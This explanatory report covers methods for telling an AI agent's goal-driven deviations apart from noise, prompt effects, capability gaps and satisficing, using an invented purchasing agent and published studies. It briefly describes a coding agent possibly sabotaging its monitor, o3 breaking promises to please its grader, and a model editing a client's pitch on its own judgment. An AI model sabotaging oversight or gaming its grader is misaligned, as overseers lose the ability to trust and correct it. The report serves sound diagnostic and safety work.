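# Telling an AI agent's goals from noise, limited ability and satisficing when it departs from its incentives

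## What a deviation is and what could explain it

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out a task by choosing actions one after another, such as searching a catalogue, editing a file or placing an order. Most current agents run on a large language model, a system that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Developers and operators usually score the agent's work with a number. In training, this number is a reward, and the training process adjusts the model to increase the reward. In everyday use, the number may be a measure of performance, such as the money a purchasing agent has saved its employer.

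Agents do not always act in the way that would earn the highest score, and the reason often matters more than the size of the shortfall. Aditya and Gerson, who investigated the motives behind odd behaviour in several openly available models, start from an imagined coding agent that has put a bug into the software that monitors it. This may be sabotage, but language models often do strange things, and the agent may instead have misunderstood its task or made an ordinary programming mistake. The company would have to respond in any of these cases, and the right response depends on whether the model was scheming or confused.

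### Incentives, deviations and goals

An agent's incentive-optimal behaviour is what it would do if it cared only about its score or reward and made no mistakes. A deviation is a choice that differs from this behaviour. It is systematic if it recurs in the same direction under the same conditions, and random if it changes from run to run and favours no direction.

A goal is an outcome the agent steers towards across varied situations, even when this lowers its score. If someone blocks one route to the outcome, the agent takes another. An agent can have a goal in this sense without wanting things as a person does.

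"Deviation" is a neutral word, because some deviations are welcome. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained copies of the model further on invented documents about its grader, the automated process that scores its work. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and others that it rewards honesty. The researchers then set a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. A version from late in the training run broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time after learning that it rewards honesty. A model that kept its promise even after learning that the grader rewards finishing would have deviated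 from its incentive, and its developers would have welcomed that.

High scores are weak evidence about goals for a related reason. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that optimises for the grader's approval and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that a system with the wrong objective may still look helpful because that serves its objective.

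To measure a deviation, an investigator needs to know the incentive-optimal choice, which sometimes has to be derived from theory. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares bargaining agents with an economic benchmark for how buyer and seller should split the gains from a deal, given how patient each side is. When the seller is patient and the buyer impatient, the benchmark gives the buyer about 13% of the gains, but the model buyers got 40.2%. When the buyer is patient and the seller impatient, the benchmark gives the buyer about 91%, but the model buyers got 70.9%. Both deviations are towards an even split. The agents may lean towards fairness, or they may hardly take patience into account, and the shares are consistent with both explanations.

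### How a language model agent produces an action

The model starts from the prompt, which is the text it receives. For a purchasing agent, the prompt would contain the operator's instructions, the order, the suppliers' quotes and a description of the tools the agent may use. The model continues this text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. As an explainer from the University of New Mexico describes, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step, and one token is then drawn at random according to those probabilities.

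A setting known as temperature makes these draws more or less spread out. The model first gives each possible token *i* a raw score *z*, and the software divides the scores by the temperature *T* before turning them into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the model can write only the tokens "A" and "B", and the raw score of "A" is higher by 1. The model writes "A" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2.

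Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning consists of sampled tokens too, so an early random choice can influence everything that follows. If the model happens to begin with delivery times instead of prices, it may choose a different supplier.

The action is a tool call. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model only emits a structured request (here, an order form with a supplier's name in it). Ordinary software carries out the request, and the result goes back into the conversation. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools. An investigator reading the purchasing records sees only the last step of this process, and something may have gone wrong at any earlier step.

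Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness, but Real Python, a programming reference site, warns that even this does not make results fully repeatable. *MemCode* (2026) reports six runs of one system on the same 1,540 questions, all at temperature zero, that differed by up to 13 correct answers. Some of the newest models no longer offer this option. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave the temperature setting out of their requests, and both models set their own amount of reasoning before they answer. Anyone who investigates such a model has to measure the noise because they cannot remove it.

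### An invented purchasing agent

This report uses the following invented example throughout. A company uses an AI agent to buy supplies. For each order, the agent chooses between supplier A and supplier B, and the company scores it only on money saved. The records contain 1,000 valid orders. The two prices differ by $10 in 500 of them and by $100 in the other 500. Within each group, each supplier is more expensive in half of the orders.

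| Price gap | Dearer supplier | Orders | Times the agent picked the dearer supplier | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | A | 250 | 78 | 31.2% |
| $10 | B | 250 | 72 | 28.8% |
| $100 | A | 250 | 46 | 18.4% |
| $100 | B | 250 | 4 | 1.6% |
| Both | Either | 1,000 | 200 | 20.0% |

An incentive-optimal agent would never have picked the more expensive supplier. This agent picked it 200 times, 150 at the small price gap and 50 at the large one.

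Real shopping agents show the same decline. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed models a mock web shop in which one product was cheaper than otherwise identical ones. When the discount was 1%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to pick the cheaper product more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o more than 25%. Models failed much less often when the discount was 10%, and newer models failed less often than older ones. The Boltzmann-rational model, which treats choice as noisy but makes better options exponentially more likely to be chosen, also predicts this decline.

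The split between the suppliers is harder to explain. At the $10 gap, the errors fall almost evenly, with 78 on A and 72 on B, but at the $100 gap, 46 of the 50 errors favour A. An agent that simply liked A should show that preference most when acting on it costs only $10, yet the errors at that gap show almost no preference for A.

### Five explanations

Sampling noise is the variation that comes from drawing words at random. If it explains a deviation, the same order, run again, will sometimes go to the other supplier, and some errors will favor each supplier. This variation can be considerable. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that, across 8,000 runs of four models on identical inputs, the steadiest model averaged 2.3 different sequences of actions and the least steady 4.2. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) notes that drawing a fresh answer often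 repairs a failure. An operator can also take a majority vote. If each small-gap order carried an independent 30% chance of error on every run, the majority of five runs would be wrong about 16% of the time.

Taking a vote across runs does not correct for prompt sensitivity, a change in behaviour caused by wording, order or format that should not matter, because every run reads the same prompt. If prompt sensitivity is the cause, errors should follow the layout, so listing B first instead of A should move the errors to B. Allouah and colleagues examined three models for position effects. All three favoured products in the top row of the page, and an instruction to ignore position did little to change this. The operator's best remedy is to redesign or shuffle what the agent sees.

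A deviation can also come from a capability gap, meaning that the agent lacks the knowledge or skill to find or carry out the best action. An agent that cannot add a delivery fee to a list price will keep failing even when comparing prices is its only task, but will improve once someone gives it the totals. A mistaken belief about what earns the score is also a capability gap. Better data, a calculator or a stronger model would fix these problems.

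Satisficing means taking the first option that meets a threshold instead of looking for the best. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term, and *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) illustrates it with a person who stops looking for an apartment once one is good enough. It is one form of bounded rationality, which means choosing sensibly with limited time, information or computation. A satisficing purchasing agent would open one supplier's quote, find it acceptable and never look at the other, so its errors should shrink when the operator demands a lower price or a full comparison. Extra skill would change little, because the agent is not using the skill it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models in March and April 2025 and found something similar. Most could estimate a block's height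 reasonably well from repeated noisy measurements, but when asked to build a tower from the tallest blocks, they often took too few measurements and did worse.

The remaining possibility is that the agent has a goal of its own, such as sending business to supplier A. If so, it should keep favouring A when the prompt is reworded, the suppliers are reordered or the run is repeated, and stop when buying from A no longer serves the outcome it is pursuing. Resampling and tidier prompts would not remove the goal, and more skill would make the agent better at pursuing it. The operator would have to retrain the agent or take away some of its authority. This explanation is the hardest of the five to establish, because a mathematical proof shows that behaviour alone cannot in general distinguish goals from mistakes.

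### Mixed causes, and consistent errors without a goal

An investigator need not pick one explanation for all 200 errors. The small-gap errors might be noise, while something else adds to the large-gap errors on A. Several motives can also contribute to the same behavior. In an experiment by Aditya and Gerson, the model Kimi K2.5 had to improve a company's funding pitch and found evidence that the main client used the company's product to surveil a population. In 65% of runs the model blew the whistle, for example by adding a warning for the investors. Removing the ethically troubling content cut the rate to 35%. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers also removed several other considerations, such as legal risk and harm to investors.

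An agent can make the same error consistently while pursuing the intended goal, so consistency alone does not show that it has a different one. Hägele and colleagues divide a model's error into variance, which is inconsistency between runs, and bias, which is consistent error. The measurement is useful, but they go too far in describing bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong goal. Suppose supplier A quotes its largest orders in euros and the agent reads the figures as dollars. A quotes 1,000 euros, which is $1,200 at $1.20 to the euro, and supplier B quotes $1,100. The agent compares 1,000 with 1,100, buys from A and overpays by $100. It will do the same on every order of this kind, which would produce a lopsided count at the large gap much like the one in the table, even though the agent is trying to save money throughout.

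Cases involving real agents are less tidy. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and research papers, and compared items that differed in one of the user's requirements. When the worse item came from a website the model tended to favour and the better one from a website it tended to avoid, the typical model chose the worse item 68% of the time. When the websites were swapped, it did so 2% of the time. Two further results suggest that the models were using the website's name as a rough guide to quality, even though a preference this strong that leads to worse choices for the user looks like a goal. Pairing one website more often with the better item in training created such a preference, and supplying information missing from the listings weakened it.

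Consistency within a single run can mislead in another way. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) let a model hand 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two helpers, one right 60% of the time and the other 50%. Over 30 such runs, the models tended to settle on one helper within the first few rounds and stay with it, even though it was often the worse one. One bad run, viewed alone, would look like loyalty to the worse helper. But in many other runs the model stuck just as firmly with the better helper, which shows that it had merely stopped exploring too soon.

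The opposite error is to dismiss scattered deviations as noise. A goal that an agent rarely acts on will look random. Suppose that noise alone makes the purchasing agent choose A in about 75 of the 250 small-gap orders where A is more expensive, and that the agent also deliberately chooses A in one order out of fifty. The deliberate choices add at most five errors. Chance alone typically moves the count by about seven in either direction from one batch of 250 to the next, so someone looking only at the totals would not notice the difference.

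## Why errors in one direction matter more than scattered errors

We can score each of an agent's choices as +1 for an error that favours supplier A, −1 for an error that favours supplier B, and 0 for a correct choice. If the errors favour A by an average of δ per choice, the expected total after N choices is Nδ, which doubles when N doubles. If the errors favour neither supplier on average, the expected total is zero, though chance will still move the actual total away from zero. The usual measure of that chance movement is the standard deviation. Its square, the variance, adds up across independent choices. If σ is the standard deviation for one choice, the standard deviation of the total is therefore σ√N, which doubles only when N quadruples.

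The ratio of the tilt to the chance movement is therefore δ√N/σ, which grows with N however small δ is. A tilt too small to detect in a hundred orders can outweigh chance in the total over a million.

In the purchasing records, A won 78 orders it should have lost because of small-gap errors and lost 72 it should have won, a net gain of 6. The large-gap errors gave it a net gain of 42 (46 minus 4). A hypothetical agent that favors neither A nor B would err equally often whichever was more expensive. Suppose it errs 30% of the time at the small gap and 10% at the large one. The table compares the observed gains with the standard deviation of that agent's net gain, then scales everything up a hundredfold.

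| Price gap | Orders | Net gain for A at the observed tilt | Standard deviation from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 500 | 6 | 10 |
| $10 | 50,000 | 600 | 102 |
| $100 | 500 | 42 | 7 |
| $100 | 50,000 | 4,200 | 67 |

A gain of 6 is what luck would produce. If it was luck, the larger batch should end within about 200 orders of zero. If A finished 600 ahead instead, the agent would have a slight lean toward A that the first 500 orders were too few to reveal. The gain of 42 is already six standard deviations from zero, and at the same rate it would be more than sixty in a batch 100 times larger.

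### Who gains and what it costs

Scattered errors favor each supplier about equally, but the company still loses money on every one because it buys from the more expensive supplier. The 150 small-gap errors cost the company $10 each, or $1,500, and the 50 large-gap errors cost $100 each, or $5,000. If the large-gap errors had split evenly, 25 to each supplier, A would have gained nothing overall, and the company would still have overpaid by $5,000.

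The psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that an insurer's pricing errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. In an example that Insurance Thought Leadership recounts, one underwriter prices a year's cover at $9,500 where a colleague would charge $16,700. The low quote probably charges less than the customer would have paid or brings in unprofitable business, and the high one may send the customer to a competitor.

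A company that cared only about its budget should therefore mind a dollar lost to scattered errors as much as a dollar lost to one-sided ones. One-sided errors do further damage because the gains all go to one supplier. Over 50,000 large-gap orders, A would win 4,200 sales it had not earned and B would lose as many, which might leave the company with a single supplier. A could also raise its prices once it noticed that the errors favored it.

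One-sided errors also help an investigator predict the next error and suggest a possible cause. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise*, describes teams firing at a target. When one team's shots cluster below and to the side of the bull's-eye, an observer can bet on where the next shot will land and may suspect a bent gunsight. When the shots scatter, no interesting hypothesis comes to mind. Pursuing a goal would make an agent's errors cluster too, but so would misreading a currency.

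### Copies of one model repeat each other's errors

The √N rule assumes that errors are independent, and errors by copies of one model often are not. Suppose N copies each estimate the cost of the same order. Each estimate has error variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average has N terms for the individual copies and N(N − 1) terms for the pairs:

Var(average) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N

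As N grows, the last term approaches zero and ρσ² remains. With a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation of the average of a hundred copies is 33% of a single copy's, compared with 10% if the copies were independent. With a million correlated copies, it is still 32%. N correlated copies carry as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, and this number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is ten here.

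Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this floor using 2.51 million answers from 15 openly available models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that one can only estimate. They split each error into the model's overall bias μ, a part shared by all its answers to the same question (with variance A), and a remainder that differs from answer to answer (with variance B). The average of N answers then has an expected squared error of μ² + A + B/N, where A is the ρσ² of the formula above. For the median model, ρ was 0.906. Teams of thirty copies reduced a single copy's error by a median of 1.7%, whereas answers with no bias on any question would have reduced it by 74–79%.

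Once the researchers controlled for the question, the copies' remaining errors were uncorrelated. The correlation between copies therefore reflected a systematic error, with each model getting the same question wrong in the same way every time, rather than copies influencing one another. Letting the copies debate cut the spread of their answers by 93% but did not change the shared error. The formula applies to any model, but the figure of 0.906 comes from small models with their reasoning modes switched off and should not be applied to a current purchasing agent.

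Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope, because different models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' multiple-choice answers on two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers. Errors were also correlated in a third dataset, in which 20 models rated 1,800 résumé-job pairs.

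The random baseline favors the argument, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) instead measured how much more two models agree than their accuracies would produce by chance. It sorted 130 models into five bands of accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its band. Similarity rose with accuracy here too. The models in both studies are now old, but newer work also finds shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

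Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the loss. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. By the formula for effective copies, the nine were worth 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, about as often as the best single judge (71.8%), while independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. An answer counted as right if it agreed with most of 100 human annotators. Kohli deliberately included many items that divided the annotators, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

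Suppose the company has a second agent check the first one's large-gap orders, and each agent alone picks the dearer supplier 10% of the time. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both are wrong, for error rates p₁ and p₂:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If the two purchasing agents were each wrong on 10% of orders and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of orders. In one of the comparisons by Gorbett and colleagues, the error correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At those correlations, both agents would be wrong on 4.2% of orders if they came from the same family and 3.3% if they came from different ones. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving the checker's error rate to 5% would lower the figure further, to 2.9%.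 The measured benefit of mixing families was also modest. Pairs of models accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time within families and 8.9% across them, and the difference reversed under another way of reading the models' verdicts.

### Bias, noise and the choice of what to average

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call the average error bias and the variability of error noise. The two combine in a simple equation, which Kahneman explains to Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*:

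mean squared error = bias² + noise²

With the +1, −1 and 0 scores, the 500 large-gap orders have a bias of 42/500, or 0.084, and a mean squared error of 50/500, or 0.1. Bias squared is 0.007, so noise makes up 93% of the error, even though 46 of the 50 mistakes favour A. Any particular order is hard to predict because the agent errs on only one large-gap order in ten. But over N independent orders, the bias contributes N² × 0.007 to the squared total and the noise only N × 0.093, so the bias contributes more from the fourteenth order onwards. A low share of bias in single decisions, which is what Hägele and colleagues measure, can therefore occur alongside a large drift over a year of purchasing.

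The book also divides noise into kinds. *How noisy is your company*, from strategy+business, illustrates them with the human examples below. They carry over to agents fairly well.

| Kind of noise | Among people | Among purchasing agents |
|---|---|---|
| Occasion noise | A radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days | The same model with the same prompt chooses differently on another run |
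| Level noise | Some judges give harsher sentences than others on average | One model, or one version of the prompt, picks the dearer supplier more often than another |
| Pattern noise | Underwriters disagree about the price of a specific policy | One model stumbles over quotes in euros and another over bulk discounts |

The effect of prompt wording can count as bias or noise, depending on which runs are included. If a company writes its prompt once and never changes it, any lean the wording causes is a bias in all its orders. Across a hundred companies, each with its own wording, the same leans would count as noise. Similarly, an agent that favours whichever supplier comes first is biased towards supplier A if the catalogue always lists A first, but only noisy if the catalogue shuffles the order. An investigator who reports a bias or noise figure should therefore say which runs, prompts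 and models it averages over.

Noise can be measured without knowing the right answer. Kahneman and colleagues compare this to looking at the back of a target, where the scatter of the holes is visible but the bull's-eye is not. Executives at one insurer expected their underwriters' prices for the same case to vary by about 10%, but they varied by about 55%. Measuring bias requires knowing the right answer, which for an agent is the incentive-optimal choice. People can recognise bias in a single decision, as Kahneman tells Nesterak, but only if they already know the reason for it, for example that an employer turned down a candidate because she is a woman. A single overpriced order from A is as consistent with noise as with a preference.

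### When scattered errors do lasting harm

Even if errors average out, a single one can cause lasting damage. If the purchasing agent pays a stranger's bank account by mistake, a later error in the other direction will not bring the money back. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company whose task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent to an earlier point would have cleared its mistaken belief but left the account with the wrong name.

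Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of this kind of system. The original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something contradicted the error before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on the contradiction. Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often a stray error leads to failure, but it shows that agents cannot be relied on to catch their own errors.

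Small errors also accumulate when each step of a task depends on the last. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. At 99% per step, its chance of finishing falls to one half after 69 steps, and at 99.9% after 693. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found that real models could do worse than this formula. When they planted more wrong answers in the record of a model's earlier turns, the model made errors more often in later turns. Models that reason before answering were largely unaffected.

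Researchers still disagree about whether the risk per step stays constant. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a constant failure rate for each minute that a human would need for the task. Ord abandoned this proposal in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) because a model with a falling rate fitted the data better. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that such data cannot settle the question, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant rate, can produce the same curve. Zhao also found in four experiments that asking a model for twice as many steps made it less accurate even on the first steps, which both versions of the task shared. An operator who estimates p from short tasks will therefore tend to be too optimistic about long ones.

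Random errors at least have a remedy. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a model solve a disk-moving puzzle of more than a million moves, drawing fresh answers at each move until one led all the others by k votes. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins the vote with probability

p^k / [p^k + (1 − p)^k]

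If each vote has a 99% chance of being right and an answer needs a four-vote lead to win, the vote goes wrong about once in 100 million moves, so the agent has roughly a 99% chance of finishing a million moves without an error. But if a systematic error lowers each vote's chance of being right to 40%, so that the right answer is the less likely one, the same procedure picks it only 16% of the time.

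## Checking that the deviation is real

Before asking why an agent deviated, an investigator should check that it did. The log may be wrong, or the investigator may be mistaken about which choice was best. Even a real deviation may have lost the agent too little reward, or happened too rarely, for the investigator to learn much from it.

### Moves the agent never made

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, correct their earlier study, in which seven language models played 1,855 games against each other and against copies of themselves. The games included a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting always earns a player more in the current round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The first release credited Kimi K2 Thinking with "strategic defection timing", but the raw transcripts showed that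 K2 had mostly not replied.

The researchers limited each reply to 1,024 tokens. Models that reason at length often used all of them on hidden reasoning and returned an empty reply. The software that read the replies then filled in a fixed move without raising an error.

| Game | Move the software filled in | Share of K2's moves affected | How K2 appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Defect | 78% | Ruthless |
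| Bluffing game | Claim the lowest number | 99.5% | Honest |
| Sealed-bid auction | Bid half the item's value, as theory recommends | 88.8% | Nearly perfect |

K2's recorded cooperation fell from 77% to 5% over the 15 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma because more of its replies were empty as the games went on, though it looked as if K2 was turning on its partner. The fault also raised the ratings of models that had replied properly in the bluffing game by 43 to 176 points, because they won easily against opponents whose moves the software was making up.

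Pechon-Elkins and Chun now count a move as valid only if the recorded action matches the one in the raw reply. They withdrew K2's profile, including a fitted rationality parameter, because too few valid moves remained.

A second silent default reversed another result. The first release reported that two models stopped bluffing entirely when the rules of the bluffing game were reworded. But the analysis software read the moves from a field that the reworded versions did not log, and reported the missing data as zero. In the recount, GPT-4o-mini bluffed on 8% of its low numbers under the original wording and on 65% to 67% under the new ones, while Claude Haiku stayed near 59% throughout. When an agent's rate is exactly zero, or it makes the same choice nearly every time, an investigator should read some raw replies before interpreting the result.

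### The forty empty replies in the purchasing log

The purchasing agent's log originally contained 1,040 orders. In 40 of them, the agent's reply was empty and the software recorded "A". Suppose ten of these fell in each of the four groups. Each would count as an error where A was more expensive and as a correct choice where B was.

| Price gap | Dearer supplier | Errors in valid orders | Errors with empty replies kept |
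|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | A | 78 of 250 (31.2%) | 88 of 260 (33.8%) |
| $10 | B | 72 of 250 (28.8%) | 72 of 260 (27.7%) |
| $100 | A | 46 of 250 (18.4%) | 56 of 260 (21.5%) |
| $100 | B | 4 of 250 (1.6%) | 4 of 260 (1.5%) |

Keeping the empty replies would have raised A's net gain at the small gap from 6 to 16, which could still be due to chance. They would have distorted the results more if all 40 had come from small-gap orders where A was more expensive. The agent would then have seemed to err 41% of the time when A was more expensive and 29% of the time when B was. Chance would produce a difference that large in fewer than one in a hundred batches, and an investigator could easily have mistaken it for a mild preference for A.

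Discarding invalid orders can bias the sample. If the agent ran out of tokens mainly on complicated orders, the remaining 1,000 are easier than the company's usual orders. The investigator should report how many orders were dropped and from which groups, and rerun them with a higher limit if possible. The company should also check whether its software bought from A in those 40 cases, since those purchases would have cost it money even though the agent didn't choose them.

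### A wrong baseline looks like a trait

The bluffing game is a case where the benchmark is wrong. Each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6, claims a number at least that high, and decides which of the opponent's claims to challenge. The higher claim earns 3 points. If a player challenges a bluff, the challenger gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4. If the challenged claim is honest, the challenger loses 2 points and the honest player gains 2.

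According to the first release, a player holding a 1, 2 or 3 should bluff 34.0% of the time. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had derived this figure from payoffs that the game did not use. They then solved the game as the models had played it and found an equilibrium (a set of strategies that neither player can improve on alone) in which players always bluff with a 1 or 2 and never with a 3, so the correct figure was two-thirds of the time.

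The claim of 6 illustrates why this is an equilibrium. A player holding a 1 claims 6 half the time, so a bluffed 6 has probability 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12, and an honest 6 has probability 1/6. So one in three claims of 6 is a bluff. Challenging a claim of 6 earns 4 × 1/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 0 on average, so the opponent gains nothing by challenging more or less often.

In rounds nine and ten, the models that actually replied bluffed on about 52% of their low numbers. That is 18 percentage points above the 34% benchmark, so someone might have called them deceptive, but 15 points below the 2/3 benchmark, so the same person might have called them honest. An error in the baseline looks like a trait of the agent, and here it also changes which trait the agent appears to have.

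The two mistakes in the first release also hid each other. The filled-in moves were never bluffs, so they pulled the recorded bluffing rate down to about 34%. The researchers then reported that the models had converged on the equilibrium.

They had made another baseline error in the prisoner's dilemma. In the first release, they compared the models with a player who always defects. That baseline assumes both players know which round is the last. They then have no reason to cooperate in that round, because no future round depends on it. Cooperating in the round before therefore achieves nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But the prompt showed only the current round number, not that the game would end after 15 rounds. Without a known last round, this reasoning doesn't apply, and cooperating for as long as the other player does can be the best strategy. The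 models cooperated in 89% to 95% of their real replies, which may not be a deviation at all, although the original baseline would make it a large sacrifice of score.

The baseline should therefore rest on the rules as implemented and the information the agent had. In games, it also depends on what the agent believes about its opponent. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) scores models' moves in two small poker games against two baselines: the best reply to the belief the model states, and the best reply to the belief that equilibrium play would justify. It also calculates how often random moves would match each baseline. The models' moves followed the two baselines about equally, so a good score on only one would not have shown which belief a model was acting on.

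A purchasing log can contain a similar error. Suppose supplier B charged a $15 delivery fee that the log left out. In the 250 small-gap orders, where A's list price was $10 higher, A would actually have been $5 cheaper. The 78 orders placed with A, which had looked like errors, would then be the only correct choices in that group.

### What the deviation cost

Economists have argued for decades about how much to infer from deviations that cost little money. In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that amount. In laboratory experiments during the 1980s, people persistently bid more than the amount that would, in theory, maximise their average earnings. James Cox, Vernon Smith and James Walker, who ran many of these experiments, concluded that bidders dislike risk. Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price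 Auctions*, objected that they had measured deviations in bids, and that expected earnings were a more natural measure. By that measure, Harrison argued, the evidence was too weak to reject the theory that bidders maximise their average earnings.

A small example shows how this can happen. Two people bid for an item that is worth a random amount between $0 and $10 to each of them, and theory recommends that each bid half of that amount. If the item is worth $6 to one bidder and the other follows the theory, the rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $5. A bid of *b* dollars (up to 5) then wins with probability b/5 and earns on average

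(6 − b) × b/5

The best bid is $3, which earns $1.80. A bid of $3.50 is 17% too high but earns only five cents less, a difference the bidder might well not notice or care about.

The same example shows a weakness in Harrison's argument, because a bid of $2.50 also earns $1.75. People who were only careless about five cents would bid too low about as often as too high. Grimm and Engelmann (2004), in *Overbidding in First Price Private Value Auctions Revisited*, credit this point to the economist Daniel Friedman, who noted that the losses in most of the experiments were nearly symmetric. A flat payoff can explain why errors are common, but something else must explain why they go in one direction.

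In *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, a reply to Harrison's paper of the same title, Cox, Smith and Walker (1992) objected to his use of median losses. A middling bid rarely wins, so changing it hardly affects earnings, and the median does not reflect the large losses from other bids. In one series of experiments, profits averaged $22.48, but bidding to maximise average earnings would have produced $48.42. The researchers had also tripled the payoffs, and with them the cost of every deviation, but bids did not change significantly.

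Later experiments gave each side some support. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium and Overbidding in Private-Value Auctions*, compared two auctions that differed in how much overbidding cost. People overbid in both, but more where it cost less. Neugebauer and Selten (2002), in *Individual Behavior of First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions*, found that consistent overbidding came largely from the feedback bidders received. They had 174 people each bid in 100 auctions against a computer. When people saw the highest competing bid only after losing, as is usual in these experiments, 75% of them overbid on average, compared with 41% when they never saw it and 48% when they always did. With the usual feedback, losers learned how much more they should have bid, but winners did not learn how much less would have been enough, so bids drifted upwards.

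According to Neugebauer and Selten, even Harrison agreed by 1992 that earnings were no more important than bids as a measure. An investigator should report both. In the purchasing records, the small-gap orders account for 75% of the errors but only 23% of the $6,500 lost. Levine and Fudenberg, in *Measuring Players' Losses in Experimental Games*, used lost payoff to judge how much several laboratory results mattered. Players lost an average of 3 to 64 cents each by not playing better, with stakes between $2 and $30.

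In *Expected Utility Theory and the Experimentalists*, Harrison (1994) later proposed counting a deviation as evidence only if it costs more than some threshold, because people may not notice or care about smaller losses. Nobody knows the right threshold, so Harrison recommends reporting results for a range of them. For the purchasing agent, all 200 errors count if the threshold is below $10. If it is anywhere from $10 to just under $100, only the 50 large-gap errors count, and 46 of those favour A, so the lopsided pattern does not depend on the $10 errors.

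However, discarding the errors that lose little money would be a mistake, because a mild goal affects mainly those choices. Cox and colleagues observe that in standard theory people maximise their gain "however flat is the payoff hill". Anyone who deviates more when the loss is smaller must therefore care about something besides the payoff, which may be a goal or may only be saving effort. Suppose the purchasing agent valued giving A an order at $20. It would always choose A when A was $10 more expensive and never when A was $100 more expensive, so an investigator who ignored every loss under $20 would discard all the evidence. It is more useful to check whether the small losses mostly favour one supplier, and the purchasing agent's were split almost evenly.

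### How many cases are enough

One of Harrison's own experiments was too small to settle the question it raised. Students chose between gambles in two pairs, designed so that anyone who maximises expected utility would choose the same way in both. With imaginary money, 7 of 20 students chose inconsistently, and with real money 3 of 20 did. With a reward scheme meant to make inconsistency costly, 1 of 20 did. Harrison acknowledges that the last drop, from 15% to 5%, could be chance.

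The number of cases needed can be worked out in advance. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether an agent that deviates in 5% of runs under one condition deviates in 10% under another. With *n* independent runs of each, the measured difference between the two rates has a standard deviation of

√{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}

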